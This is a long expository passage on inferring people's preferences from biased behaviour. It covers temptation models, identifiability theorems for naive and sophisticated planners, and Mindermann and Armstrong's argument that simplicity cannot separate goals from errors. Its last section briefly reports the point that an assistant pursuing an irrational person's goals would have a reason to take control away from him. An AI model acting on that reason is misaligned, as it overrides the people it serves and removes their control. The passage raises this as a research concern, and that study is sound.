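- To give the planner a fixed horizon, it returns zero once the delay exceeds the horizon.
- To make the planner neglect rare events, it replaces the exact average over outcomes with a handful of simulated ones.

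The methods for working backwards stay the same, so the modeller doesn't have to derive a new inference procedure for each bias.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the neglect of rare events with a hiker, John, who chooses a spectacular tall peak over a short one although he knows the tall one carries a small risk of death or injury. If the risk is 1 per cent and he imagines ten climbs, there is about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of them ends in disaster, and in that case he goes up however much he fears an accident. An observer who assumed he had done the full calculation would conclude that he thinks the better view is worth a 1 per cent risk of disaster. A model that allows for the bias treats the number of imagined climbs as another unknown, and when that number is large, John plans almost perfectly.

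WebPPL also allows one inference to contain another, which the tutorial *Social cognition* recommends for modelling someone who is herself reasoning. The observer can simulate a woman who infers from an awning whether the café is open, then work out her tastes from what she does next. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford announced an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan that teaches such models with code readers can edit and run in the browser.

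A bias is easy to add only if the program can already represent it. *What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the word "bias" covers mathematical objects of very different types, which is why none of its author's toy examples of biased agents seemed very general. In the program above, k is a number, a false belief is a probability distribution, and naivety is a mistaken rule for predicting oneself. The program can't represent framing effects, where people choose differently when the same options are worded differently, because its states record where the person is but not how the choice was worded. To add framing effects, the modeller would first have to redesign the states.

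Each program also describes one kind of person in one setting, and mixes the rules of the street map with assumptions about how people think. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, propose to separate the two with memo, a programming language built around words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". They also consider a reduced version of memo, without false beliefs, to represent how a three-year-old might understand other people. Comparing the two versions shows exactly what the child would have to add. A language like this makes it easier to write down a bias catalog and compare it with another, but doesn't establish whether real people have those biases.

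### How explanations compete for the same path

The observer scores an explanation by the probability it gives the observed path, averaged over everything the explanation leaves open, such as the person's utilities. An explanation that makes the path likely only for a narrow range of utilities therefore scores low. Statisticians call this effect Bayesian Occam's razor, and it follows from the averaging without a separate penalty.

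The doughnut map from earlier shows how large the effect can be. The side-road shop is 2 steps away, the main-road shop 3 and the café 5, and the woman stops at the main-road shop. Suppose the observer thinks the utility of each kind of lunch could be anything from 0 to 10. Under temptation, she is a naive planner with k = 1. Under ignorance and taste, she doesn't discount and takes the shortest way to the lunch she likes best. Under noise, she picks one of three directions at each step and tosses a coin at the door.

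| Explanation | What her tastes must be like | Average probability of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | café worth 2 to 3 times as much as a doughnut | 0.08 |
| Ignorance of the side-road shop | doughnut worth more than the café | 0.50 |
| Taste for the main-road shop's doughnuts | those doughnuts also worth more than the café | 0.67 |
| Noise | anything | 0.02 |

If the four explanations start out equally likely, temptation ends up with a probability of about 7 per cent. Suppose the observer then learns that she knows both shops, that their doughnuts are identical, and that she values the café above a doughnut. This rules out taste and ignorance, leaving noise as the only rival to temptation. The average for temptation doubles to 0.17, because half of the utilities that counted against it are excluded, and its probability rises to 90 per cent. Her path is the same in both cases, so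 the change comes from the observer's background knowledge.

The result also depends on the range of utilities the observer considers, so uniform priors aren't neutral between explanations. If a café meal could be worth anything up to 20, temptation would average 0.17 and ignorance 0.25, and the sixfold gap between them would shrink to a factor of 1.5.

Two explanations can also combine to account for what someone did. In another example from Evans and colleagues, you promise a friend comments on a paper and never write them. As with Alice's delays, an observer who allows for discounting attributes part of your failure to impatience, and so infers a stronger desire to help than an observer who assumes good planning would.

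### How people explained the same paths

To check whether the model's inferences were plausible, Evans and colleagues showed people a man taking either the naive planner's path, which ends at the doughnut shop, or the sophisticated planner's detour to the vegetarian café.

In the first experiment, two groups totalling 120 people each saw one of these paths. They knew that the man had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had already seen two outings that suggested he liked the café best. They then rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. On both paths they rated temptation, which he had either given in to or avoided, above a wish for variety, a plain liking for doughnuts and a plain liking for long walks. The calculation above would lead us to expect this once taste and ignorance are mostly ruled out. Temptation was on the list, so the participants did not have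 to think of it themselves, but the list came from a pilot study in which people had explained the paths in their own words.

The second experiment took the background knowledge away. The 31 people who saw the naive path and the 40 who saw the sophisticated one knew nothing about the man's tastes or beliefs. The two doughnut shops could now differ in quality, and on the longer route a noodle shop was closed. Participants wrote their own explanations, such as "He did not know there was a closer location", and the researchers sorted them into four categories, each of which they had translated into a condition on the model:

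- He doesn't know that the nearer doughnut shop is open, so his probability for it is below 0.15.
- He wrongly thinks that the noodle shop is open, so his probability for it is above 0.85.
- He prefers the farther doughnut shop, so its utility is higher.
- He is time-inconsistent, so his planner type is naive or sophisticated.

Few explanations fell outside these categories, which suggests that the model covers most of the explanations people think of for this scene. For each category, the researchers calculated the probability of the path under the model, assuming that condition held. The model's top three categories matched people's top three for both paths. Two random rankings of four categories would share their top three a quarter of the time, so this is a fairly easy test to pass. The model's scores also don't account for how common each condition is in general, which people presumably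 consider when they explain a stranger's behavior.

### Doughnuts twice, the café once

In the third experiment, fifty people saw the three outings mentioned earlier, two to a doughnut shop and one to the vegetarian café, and were asked directly about the man's preferences. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, based on the long route he takes to get there. The detour can be explained as a way of avoiding temptation, and the doughnut trips as lapses. The main rival explanation is noise, and the probability that he prefers the café rises if the observer thinks heavy noise less likely from the start. A model without time inconsistency gives very uncertain predictions of what he will do next.

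Of the 50 participants, 27 (54 per cent) thought he preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with the model, but if everyone had tossed a coin, 27 or more would have picked the café about a third of the time. The paper gives a 95 per cent margin of 7 percentage points, which is the size of one standard error for a sample of 50. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 40 to 68 per cent.

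The two figures also measure different things, since the model's 0.59 is one observer's confidence and the 54 per cent is a share of participants. If every participant had been 59 per cent confident that the café was preferred, and had named the likelier preference, all 50 would have said the café.

The experiment provides evidence against the simpler theory that people assume a person prefers whatever he chooses most often. If that were true, nearly everybody should have said doughnuts. But some of those who said the café may have been guessing, and some of those who said doughnuts may have thought that the man loved doughnuts but wanted a change that day. The model can't represent such a change, because it gives the man the same utilities on every outing.

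### What agreement with people can show

Evans and colleagues chose human judgment as their standard because they assumed that people are experts at understanding each other in simple, familiar scenes. This is a sensible first check, since we would want to know why a model inferred that someone loves long walks when most people think he is avoiding doughnuts. But they also conclude that their more realistic models of decision-making supported "more accurate preference inferences". The experiments can't show that, because the man on the map, like the animated dot in the maze, has no true preference to check the inferences against.

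People and models could also agree and both be wrong. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni propose in *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support* that people prefer explanations that are simple and that make the behaviour sensible for a rational person. Someone who didn't know about the nearer shop acted sensibly given what he knew, but someone who gave in to temptation did not. Participants in the second experiment may have favoured ignorance because they like to think of others as rational. The model favoured ignorance because few utilities are consistent with giving in to temptation. If the man had been weak-willed, both would have misjudged him, but their agreement would still have counted as a success for the model.

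People also judge some mistakes better than others. In Alanqary and colleagues' puzzle experiments, people often couldn't tell what kind of mistake they had just seen, though their guesses about the goal were close to the model's. A standard based on human judgment is therefore most useful where people have plenty of experience and least useful for biases they tend to overlook in others, which are the biases an observer would most like help with.

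### Towards realistic tasks and known goals

Evans and colleagues ended by calling for more realistic domains and for alternatives to human judgment. Later work has made progress on each, but rarely on both at once.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) revisits the closed restaurant. A character first heads for a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and eats at a Chinese one, with a Mexican one as the third option. The method that combined a language model with inverse planning correctly inferred that he liked Japanese food best and Chinese food second. ReAct and Reflexion, two methods that prompt a language model to reason in words, assigned growing confidence to a preference for Chinese food because he ended up at the Chinese restaurant. The correct answer here is what a rational observer should conclude about an invented character,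 so the standard is now the modeller's judgment instead of ordinary people's. The scenario is also still small.

Driving studies are more realistic. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* uses traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset of real driving. The researchers simulated 80 drives for each of 215 combinations of attention biases. They could check every estimate because they had set the biases themselves. They left inferring rewards and biases together to future work.

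Kim and colleagues inferred a reward and a limit on planning together from the behavior of real people. Both of their tasks have a published scoring rule. The street-crossing task rewards progress and finishing early and deducts points for collisions, while the highway task awards points at a rate that grows with the square of the driver's speed. The scoring rule partly substitutes for a known goal, because it shows what the game rewarded but not how much each player cared about the score. But the researchers mainly measured how well the method predicts people's moves, not whether the inferred reward is right.

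Other researchers have changed what the observer infers or whom it observes. Hoiles and colleagues (2020) infer both a person's reward and their cost of gathering information, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone who acts badly at first and improves with practice, and proves for which kinds of learner an observer is guaranteed to find the reward. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), the demonstrators are language models that play multi-round games with a partner. The paper models the utility of outcomes separately from the value of moves, because players with the same preferences can choose different moves if they plan differently or expect different behavior from their partners.

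Experimenters studying limited planning can assign people a goal, so they know what the true goal is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could count how often their algorithm inferred the right goal because they had given each player a task, such as reaching the red gem. Temptation is harder to study this way, because a person told to head for the café isn't tempted by doughnuts she doesn't want. She has to be tempted by something she actually wants, and then the experimenter can't be certain what she prefers. She could state her preference in advance, but *What are biases anyway* notes that treating a stated preference as the real one assumes the statement is accurate, just as inferring a preference from her choices assumes she is fully rational.

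## Whether behaviour identifies the goal when the right bias is modelled

In experiments on temptation, there is no sure way to check what the tempted person really prefers. But we can answer a narrower question mathematically, which is whether unlimited observation of a person's behaviour would single out one reward function if the observer's catalog contained her actual bias and the observer knew its strength. If so, the reward function is *identifiable* from that kind of behaviour. If not, more data of the same kind will never help.

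Some rewards differ in ways that no behaviour could reveal. Adding 10 to the value of both lunches for the woman choosing between salad and a pastry at the corner leaves her probability of turning right at 0.73, because the noisy-rational rule depends only on differences in utility. Rewards that produce the same behaviour form an *equivalence class*, and an observer can learn from behaviour only which class contains the true reward. That may be enough, since adding 10 to every lunch doesn't change which one she prefers. But a class can also contain rewards under which different choices would be best for her.

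### What a consistent planner reveals

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour in people who discount exponentially and err only at random. Two rewards do so if and only if they differ by two kinds of change.

The first is *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, with interest, on leaving:

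new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 at the corner and zero elsewhere. Arriving at the corner then adds 9 to her reward, and leaving it subtracts 10. One step before the corner, she discounts that later loss to 9, so the two cancel. At the corner, every way out subtracts the same 10, so her choice there doesn't change either.

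The second change, *redistribution*, concerns actions with uncertain results. If a short cut leads to a park half the time and to a building site the other half, rewards of 4 and 0 for the two places produce the same behaviour as rewards of 2 and 2, because only the average affects her choice.

Both changes are harmless as long as the environment and the discounting stay the same, since all the rewards in the class then rank policies in the same order. Random error helps the observer infer utilities. An observer who knows α can work out from a probability of 0.73 that the two lunches differ by 1 in utility, whereas a person who never erred would reveal only which was better.

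The guarantee no longer holds when the observer uses the inferred reward in a different environment. If the short cut is rerouted so that it always leads to the park, it is worth 4 under the first reward and 2 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transitions, a reward from the right class may have the wrong optimal policy. The same is true of a change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. These worst-case results show that the class contains misleading rewards, but not how likely an observer with sensible prior beliefs is to choose one.

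### Three responses to a change of mind

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, extend the analysis to every discount function, including hyperbolic discounting and a fixed planning horizon. They add a *resolute planner* to the naive and sophisticated ones. This planner makes a plan at the start and keeps to it even when her preferences change.

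In one example, joining a gym has a utility of −1, exercising one step later has a utility of −16, and the benefit a step after that is 30. With hyperbolic discounting at a rate of k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 when viewed from home, so it looks worthwhile. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. The resolute planner joins and exercises. The naive planner joins and then goes home. The sophisticated planner foresees that it would go home, so it never joins. With exponential discounting, all three would follow an optimal policy.

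To see what each planner reveals, suppose the observer knows the costs but not the benefit, and nobody makes random errors:

| Benefit of exercise | Resolute planner | Naive planner | Sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 27 | stays at home | stays at home | stays at home |
| 27 to 32 | joins and exercises | joins, then goes home | stays at home |
| Above 32 | joins and exercises | joins and exercises | joins and exercises |

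The naive planner's behaviour is the most informative, because it is different in each of the three ranges. If the planners make random errors and the data are unlimited, the sophisticated planner's behaviour reveals more than the table shows. She sometimes joins the gym by mistake, and her choices there show how she compares exercising with going home.

Skalse and Abate prove that noisy naive planners and noisy sophisticated planners each determine the reward up to their own version of potential shaping. As with exponential discounting, one number for each state can still be chosen freely. But the changes that leave behaviour the same no longer follow a simple formula, because a bonus and a deduction that cancel from one distance don't cancel from another. With k = 1, a bonus of 1 for entering a state and a deduction of 2 for leaving it cancel from one step before the state (1 − 2/2 = 0)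 but not from two steps before (1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6), so rewards elsewhere have to change to compensate. Skalse and Abate find the necessary changes by working backwards from the end of the task.

The results apply to tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. The exact class for resolute planners is still unknown, partly because a resolute planner's choice in a state can depend on when she reaches it. The sophisticated planner in these theorems expects her later self to make no random errors, but the one in Evans and colleagues' model allows for them, so the results may not carry over exactly to that model.

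### Waiting for a treat or putting off a chore

A small decision tree shows why the remaining ambiguity matters. A person can do something now, which ends the task, or wait, in which case something else happens two steps later. The observer knows that k = 1 and α = 1, and sees that she waits 73 per cent of the time. Two very different situations fit:

| | Utility now | Utility later | Later utility as felt now | Chance she waits | Best choice without discounting |
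|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastry now or café meal later | 3 | 12 | 4 | 0.73 | wait |
| Short form now or longer form later | −2 | −3 | −1 | 0.73 | act now |

In both cases, waiting feels better by exactly 1. In the first she is waiting for a better lunch, and in the second she is putting off a chore that will get worse. An assistant trying to correct for her impatience should encourage her to wait in the first case and to act in the second. An observer who sees only whether she waits can't tell which case it is, however much data they collect.

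Skalse and Abate use a tree of this shape in their proof. They add any number x to the immediate reward and x divided by the discount weight to the delayed one, which leaves the person's behaviour unchanged. Here x is −5 and the weight is 1/3, so 3 becomes −2 and 12 becomes −3. Under a different discount function, the two changes no longer balance, and a large enough x reverses the optimal choice. So for any true reward, some other reward produces the same behaviour in this tree but has a different optimal policy for an exponential discounter.

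The tree was chosen to make the problem appear, but a second theorem covers nearly every environment in which actions matter. It requires only that the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 gives that reward a weight of 1/2, so the theorem applies to every exponential discount factor except 1/2. The proof uses a bonus for entering a state and a larger deduction for leaving it, with the state chosen so that no earlier choice is affected.

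An observer who knows a person's bias perfectly may predict her behaviour perfectly in the environment where they observed her and still not know what she would do without the bias. This is a serious limitation, because the observer modelled the bias to find out what she wants apart from it.

In practice, an observer can usually rule out implausible goals. The theorems allow every possible reward function, including odd ones that reward someone for reaching a street corner and penalise her for leaving it. Evans and colleagues exclude such rewards by attaching utility to restaurants and penalising walking by a fixed amount. Restrictions like these can remove much of the ambiguity, but the conclusion then depends on whether they are true, which the behaviour may not show.

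### When the impatience is unknown too

Economists who fit planning models to people's choices often have to estimate the discounting as well. In the lunch example, let w be the weight the person gives to an outcome two steps away. Her log odds of waiting (the logarithm of the chance that she waits divided by the chance that she doesn't) equal the difference in felt utility:

log odds of waiting = w × later utility − utility now

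The observed log odds are 1. If the pastry is worth 3, the café meal could be worth 12 with w = 1/3, 5 with w = 0.8, or 4 with no discounting, and each combination fits the data perfectly.

Rust, and later Magnac and Thesmar, showed that this problem is general. In standard dynamic choice models, choices do not identify the discount factor without further restrictions. If the rest of the planner is also unknown, almost any planner can be paired with a reward that fits the behaviour. The woman's choice to walk past one doughnut shop and stop at another revealed something about her k only because the model assumed that doughnuts were worth the same at both shops.

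One useful restriction, which Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov rely on, is that some change in future prospects leaves the present payoff unchanged. Suppose, for example, that a voucher for the café raises the woman's log odds of buying the meal by 3 when she is already at the counter. The voucher is therefore worth 3 to her when she can use it immediately. If learning of the same voucher two steps earlier raises her log odds of waiting by only 1, the weight she gives to a payoff at that delay must be 1/3.

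Repeating the measurement at another delay can identify present bias. If a quasi-hyperbolic discounter's weights on rewards one and two periods away are 0.672 and 0.645, their ratio gives δ = 0.96, so β = 0.672/0.96 = 0.70.

The method depends on the voucher having no effect on present utility. If looking forward to it makes the wait more pleasant by 0.5, the log odds rise by 1.5 instead of 1, and the observer estimates the weight as 1/2, which is too high. The observer could not detect this mistake from these choices alone.

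### Changing the situation

Observing the person in a second environment can distinguish explanations that predict the same behaviour in the first. Suppose the later event in the decision tree happens after five steps, so its weight falls from 1/3 to 1/6. If she is choosing between the café meal and the pastry, the meal feels worth 2 and the pastry 3, so she waits only 27 per cent of the time. If she is choosing between the two forms, the longer one feels like −0.5 and the short one −2, so she waits 82 per cent of the time. A longer delay makes a treat less attractive but a chore easier to put off. From her behaviour at the two delays, the observer can work out both utilities exactly.

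According to Skalse and Abate, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity for consistent planners. The calculation above works for a hyperbolic discounter, but it assumes that her values and her k are the same in both environments. Wiegand found that discounting varies systematically within the same people, which makes the assumption of a constant k doubtful.

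Offering a commitment is another way to change the situation. When the sophisticated planner stays away from the gym, the observer can infer only that the benefit is below 32. Suppose the gym offers a contract with a fine of 3 for leaving without exercising. Once she is at the gym, the fine would make her exercise if the benefit were above 26. When she decides at home, she wants to be held to exercising only if the benefit is above 27. If she signs, the observer can place the benefit between 27 and 32, because she would otherwise have no use for the contract. A naive planner would see no need for the contract, but she has already revealed the same range by joining and going home.

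### People who come to look sophisticated

Asking people what they believe can also narrow the possibilities. In the earlier example of the closed café, the lowest value the woman could have placed on a meal there depended on how sure she was that it was open. If she says she was 90 per cent sure, she must have valued the meal at more than 7.9.

But the bias may produce the stated belief, as with the student's belief about parties in the model by Heidhues and colleagues. They also ask what an economist would conclude about payday-loan borrowers who misread themselves in the same way. The economist has unlimited data on how much the borrowers borrow, how much they predict they will borrow, and how much they would pay to borrow slightly less. She assumes that the borrowers know how useful the money is to them.

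For inexperienced borrowers, she correctly estimates both the true present-bias factor β and the perceived factor β̃. She also gets β̃ right for experienced borrowers, because the amount they would pay to borrow less depends on how much weight they think the future deserves and how much they expect to give it. But experienced borrowers predict their borrowing perfectly, so she concludes that they are sophisticated, with β equal to β̃. Her model fits the data without error, so she can't detect the mistake from the fit.

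The estimates by Allcott and colleagues show a similar pattern. Inexperienced borrowers had a β of 0.73 and a β̃ of 0.92, while for experienced borrowers both were 0.86. If experience had taught people how impatient they were, β̃ should have fallen to about 0.73. Instead, about two thirds of the gap closed because the estimate of β was higher. However, the two groups were made up of different borrowers, who may also have differed in other ways.

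Adding this kind of self-deception to the catalog would not solve the problem as long as circumstances stay the same, because two explanations would fit equally well, a truly sophisticated person and a partially naive one with a false belief about the benefits. A change in circumstances can distinguish them. In the basic version of the model, a person expects to respond to a change in future costs β̃/β times as strongly as he actually does. With β = 0.7 and β̃ = 0.9, a smoker who expects to cut out nine cigarettes a day cuts out seven. Heidhues and colleagues note that the exact ratio doesn't hold in every version. They also predict that the person will be overconfident again in a new setting, such as a different diet, because he never learned that impatience was the cause.

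### Comparing short stretches of behaviour

When a person acts, she chooses among the options available in her current state. She never chooses between being in one state and being in another, so her behaviour leaves one number for each state undetermined. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study data that allow such comparisons. They assume that a person sees two *partial trajectories*, which are short sequences of states and actions that can start in different states, and says which she prefers.

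In their model she gives each sequence a score:

score = sum of the rewards along the sequence + V(final state)

V is the further reward she expects after the sequence ends. She chooses between the two sequences by the noisy-rational rule, with α = 1. Her beliefs about the world affect her choices only through V, so they can be wrong without distorting the reward.

For example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure on the right. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers a sequence in which it moves left. An observer who assumed she understood the grid would conclude that she values the left edge for itself. Marklund and Van Roy's model instead gives the left edge a high V because she thinks it is close to the treasure.

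They prove that if a reward and V together fit all of a person's comparisons, the reward must rank whole futures as she would. The observer doesn't have to know what she believes. The proof assumes that she judges each sequence by imagining how the future would continue from its end, and that this starting point has no lasting influence on the future she imagines. It also compares futures in the limit where discounting disappears, so it addresses false beliefs but not hyperbolic discounting.

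These comparisons can also reveal potential shaping. Without discounting, the bonuses and deductions cancel along a sequence except at its two ends. A change in V can offset the remaining term at the end but nothing can offset the one at the start, so comparing two sequences that start in different places will reveal the shaping.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the other side of the grid. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even for this small grid, a real person taking ten seconds per comparison would need more than 40 hours.

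The researchers had made this test harder by leaving out pairs of sequences that ended on the same square. In such pairs V is the same for both sequences, so the person's beliefs don't affect her choice. Using only same-square pairs made learning faster, especially when differences in V were large. But the simulated people chose exactly as the model assumed, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people's comparisons would work as well.

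### Choosing tasks for what they reveal

An observer who can choose the task can look for one in which different kinds of people would act differently. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey and colleagues, July 2026) does this for two limits on planning, the planning horizon (one, two or three steps) and memory (the last two or the last five values the person has seen).

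The task is a branching tree with a hidden reward of −4, −2, 2 or 4 at each point. A participant can pay 1 to reveal a reward, as often as she likes, before choosing a path from the root to the end of a branch. The researchers simulated planners with each combination of limits on trees of different depths. They calculated each tree's *expected information gain*, which is how much seeing the planner's behaviour should reduce the observer's uncertainty about the limits, on average.

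The table shows how often the most probable answer was correct in these simulations. Guessing at random would be right a third of the time for the horizon alone and a sixth of the time for both limits together.

| Depth of tree | Horizon, with memory fixed at two values | Horizon and memory together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.72 | not reported |

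Planners with different limits behaved the same way in the shallowest tree, so it gave no information about those limits. Deeper trees generally gave more, but the best depth depended on the purpose. A depth of 6 gave the most information about the horizon alone, and a depth of 5 gave the most about both limits. Trees of depth 3 or 4 gave the most information per click, which matters if participants' time is scarce.

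In a separate test, exact inference recovered the horizon every time at depth 5, and both limits every time at depth 4. All the scores in that test are multiples of a third or a sixth, which suggests that it used only one simulated dataset for each combination of limits. The figures in the table are probably more reliable.

The researchers also report perfect recovery at depth 2 for planners with a one-step horizon and the smaller memory. They suggest that simple strategies are easy to recognise in small trees, but it is more likely that the method returned that combination every time. It was right in only a sixth of all cases at that depth, as it would be if it always returned the same one of the six combinations.

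Calculating the information gain exactly is slow, so the researchers trained a neural network to approximate it. The network ranked the trees in the same order as the exact calculation, but it was much worse at identifying the planner. At depth 5 it got both limits right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for exact inference.

These simulations test whether an observer can infer a person's planning limits, not her goals, because the observer already knew all the rewards. The results could still help with inferring goals if an observer first measured a person's planning horizon on such a tree and then used it to interpret her behaviour on a task where the goal is unknown. This would work only if she planned equally far ahead on both tasks, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that planning depth can change even within a single task.

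## Which departures from a goal count as mistakes

Measuring a person's planning horizon helps an observer infer her goal only if a short horizon is a limitation. It could also be part of what she wants, since she may care only about the next few steps. Every entry in a bias catalog requires the modeller to decide whether it is a limitation or a preference. Evans and colleagues model a woman who stops for a doughnut on her way to a café. They put the discounting in the planner and the value of each lunch in the reward function, so her stop counts as a mistake. If another modeller put the discounting in the reward function, she would want whatever is close, and stopping would be the right choice for her. Both models predict the same route, so her behaviour can't justify choosing one over the other.

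### Many goals for the same behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person as a *planner* applied to a reward function:

planner(reward function) = behaviour

The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The setup also assumes that the observer knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. The observer only has to split this behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

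Take the smoker who wishes to quit but smokes whenever a cigarette is at hand. Each row of the table describes a pair that produces exactly his behaviour:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Gives in to whatever is at hand | Abstaining is better than smoking |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
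| Does what he does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Turns the reward upside down, then gives in to whatever is at hand | Smoking is better than abstaining |

The top row gives the intended explanation. The second describes a perfect planner who wants exactly the life he has, and the third describes a man who always does what he likes least. The planner that ignores the reward is compatible with any reward function, which proves Mindermann and Armstrong's basic theorem that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward function. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore can't rule out any goal.

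This ambiguity is worse than the ambiguity within a fixed catalog, which an observer can often reduce by watching the person in a second environment. A second environment doesn't help here, because a planner that ignores its reward fits the behaviour in every environment. An assistant also can't guarantee a small loss by choosing a cautious policy. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong show that if the largest possible loss from pursuing the wrong goal is 100, every policy loses at least 50 under some reward function.

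### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They then argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also contains it, because a short program can apply the planner to the reward function.
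2. Given the behaviour, a few more lines of code produce the strange pairs, such as a planner that takes the highest reward and a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
3. The strange pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the intended one.

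These proofs apply to a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the conversions are short. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the intended pair, but they would have to know that pair already.

Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but do not prove, that the intended pair is more complex than the strange ones. Their main argument is that judgements about error contain details that the behaviour doesn't. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how much of each price was error, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a 1974 study of a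 puzzle about risky choices sometimes changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. Any split into goal and error therefore includes information about whoever made it. Mindermann and Armstrong also point out that people have long tried and failed to find a simple method of making the split, but this is weaker evidence, since a simple method could still be hard to find.

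The conjecture matters because a simplicity prior typically halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of program. If the intended pair were 20 bits shorter than a strange one, the prior would favour it by about a million to one. The theorems limit how much longer the strange pairs can be, but the intended pair could still be the shortest of all if the most compact description of human behaviour worked by planning towards goals. The claim that a simplicity prior would favour the strange pairs therefore depends on the conjecture. The reversed pair is a problem even without the conjecture, because a program that looks for the lowest value need be no longer than one that looks for the highest.

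Other measures of simplicity don't clearly help. Mindermann and Armstrong sketch a proof that the results still hold if longer running times also count against a program, although for some of the strange pairs the planner must read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the simplest strange pairs, but probably not mixtures of those pairs.

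### What a catalog assumes

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that the observer can't derive these from observation alone. They compare this with Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. People must share some normative assumptions, because they often agree about each other's goals and mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer people's goals.

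A hand-written bias catalog is an assumption of this kind. The one by Evans and colleagues allows three types of planner, none of which seeks what it likes least, and it attaches utility to restaurants instead of to whatever the person does, so the strange pairs never arise. The theorem therefore explains why an observer needs a catalog, and is not an objection to using one.

But the catalog then has to be justified by something other than its fit to behaviour, because the pairs it excludes fit just as well. A discounting model explained Alice's eight-day delay in starting her paper better than random error did, which was evidence that her choices follow a hyperbolic curve but not that the curve is an error.

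One possible defence is to look at how a person reaches her decisions. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call. An observer who could read her decision procedure would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

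This works only if the observer knows what each part of the procedure represents, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a labelled program. For example, *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) warns against treating high activity in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward, as a direct measure of welfare, because the signals there depend on context.

### Doing better than the person

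Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument without the theorems. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only needs to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem far from solved.

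Christiano's reason is that observers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, which leads only to a perfect copy of the person. A perfect copy of the smoker smokes whenever the smoker does, so an assistant that imitated it would be no better at quitting. To do better, the assistant has to know which parts of the smoker's behaviour to leave out, and only a model of his mistakes specifies that. Better prediction can't supply this model, because the table doesn't distinguish his good decisions from his bad ones. Christiano doubts that a model of human imperfections would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

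The table also contains the smoker's own statement that he wants to quit, but trusting his words over his actions is another normative assumption.

Christiano accepts that simple error models have worked in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. But his comparison with a complete model of behaviour may be too pessimistic for more modest purposes. An assistant that helps someone quit smoking needs to know that smoking is a mistake for them, but it doesn't need a theory of all their other errors.

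Someone still has to decide whether smoking is a mistake, and a wrong decision could do harm. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that an assistant pursuing an irrational person's goals would have a reason to take control away from him. The more of his behaviour the catalog of mistakes covers, the stronger that reason becomes.

### When earlier and later choices conflict

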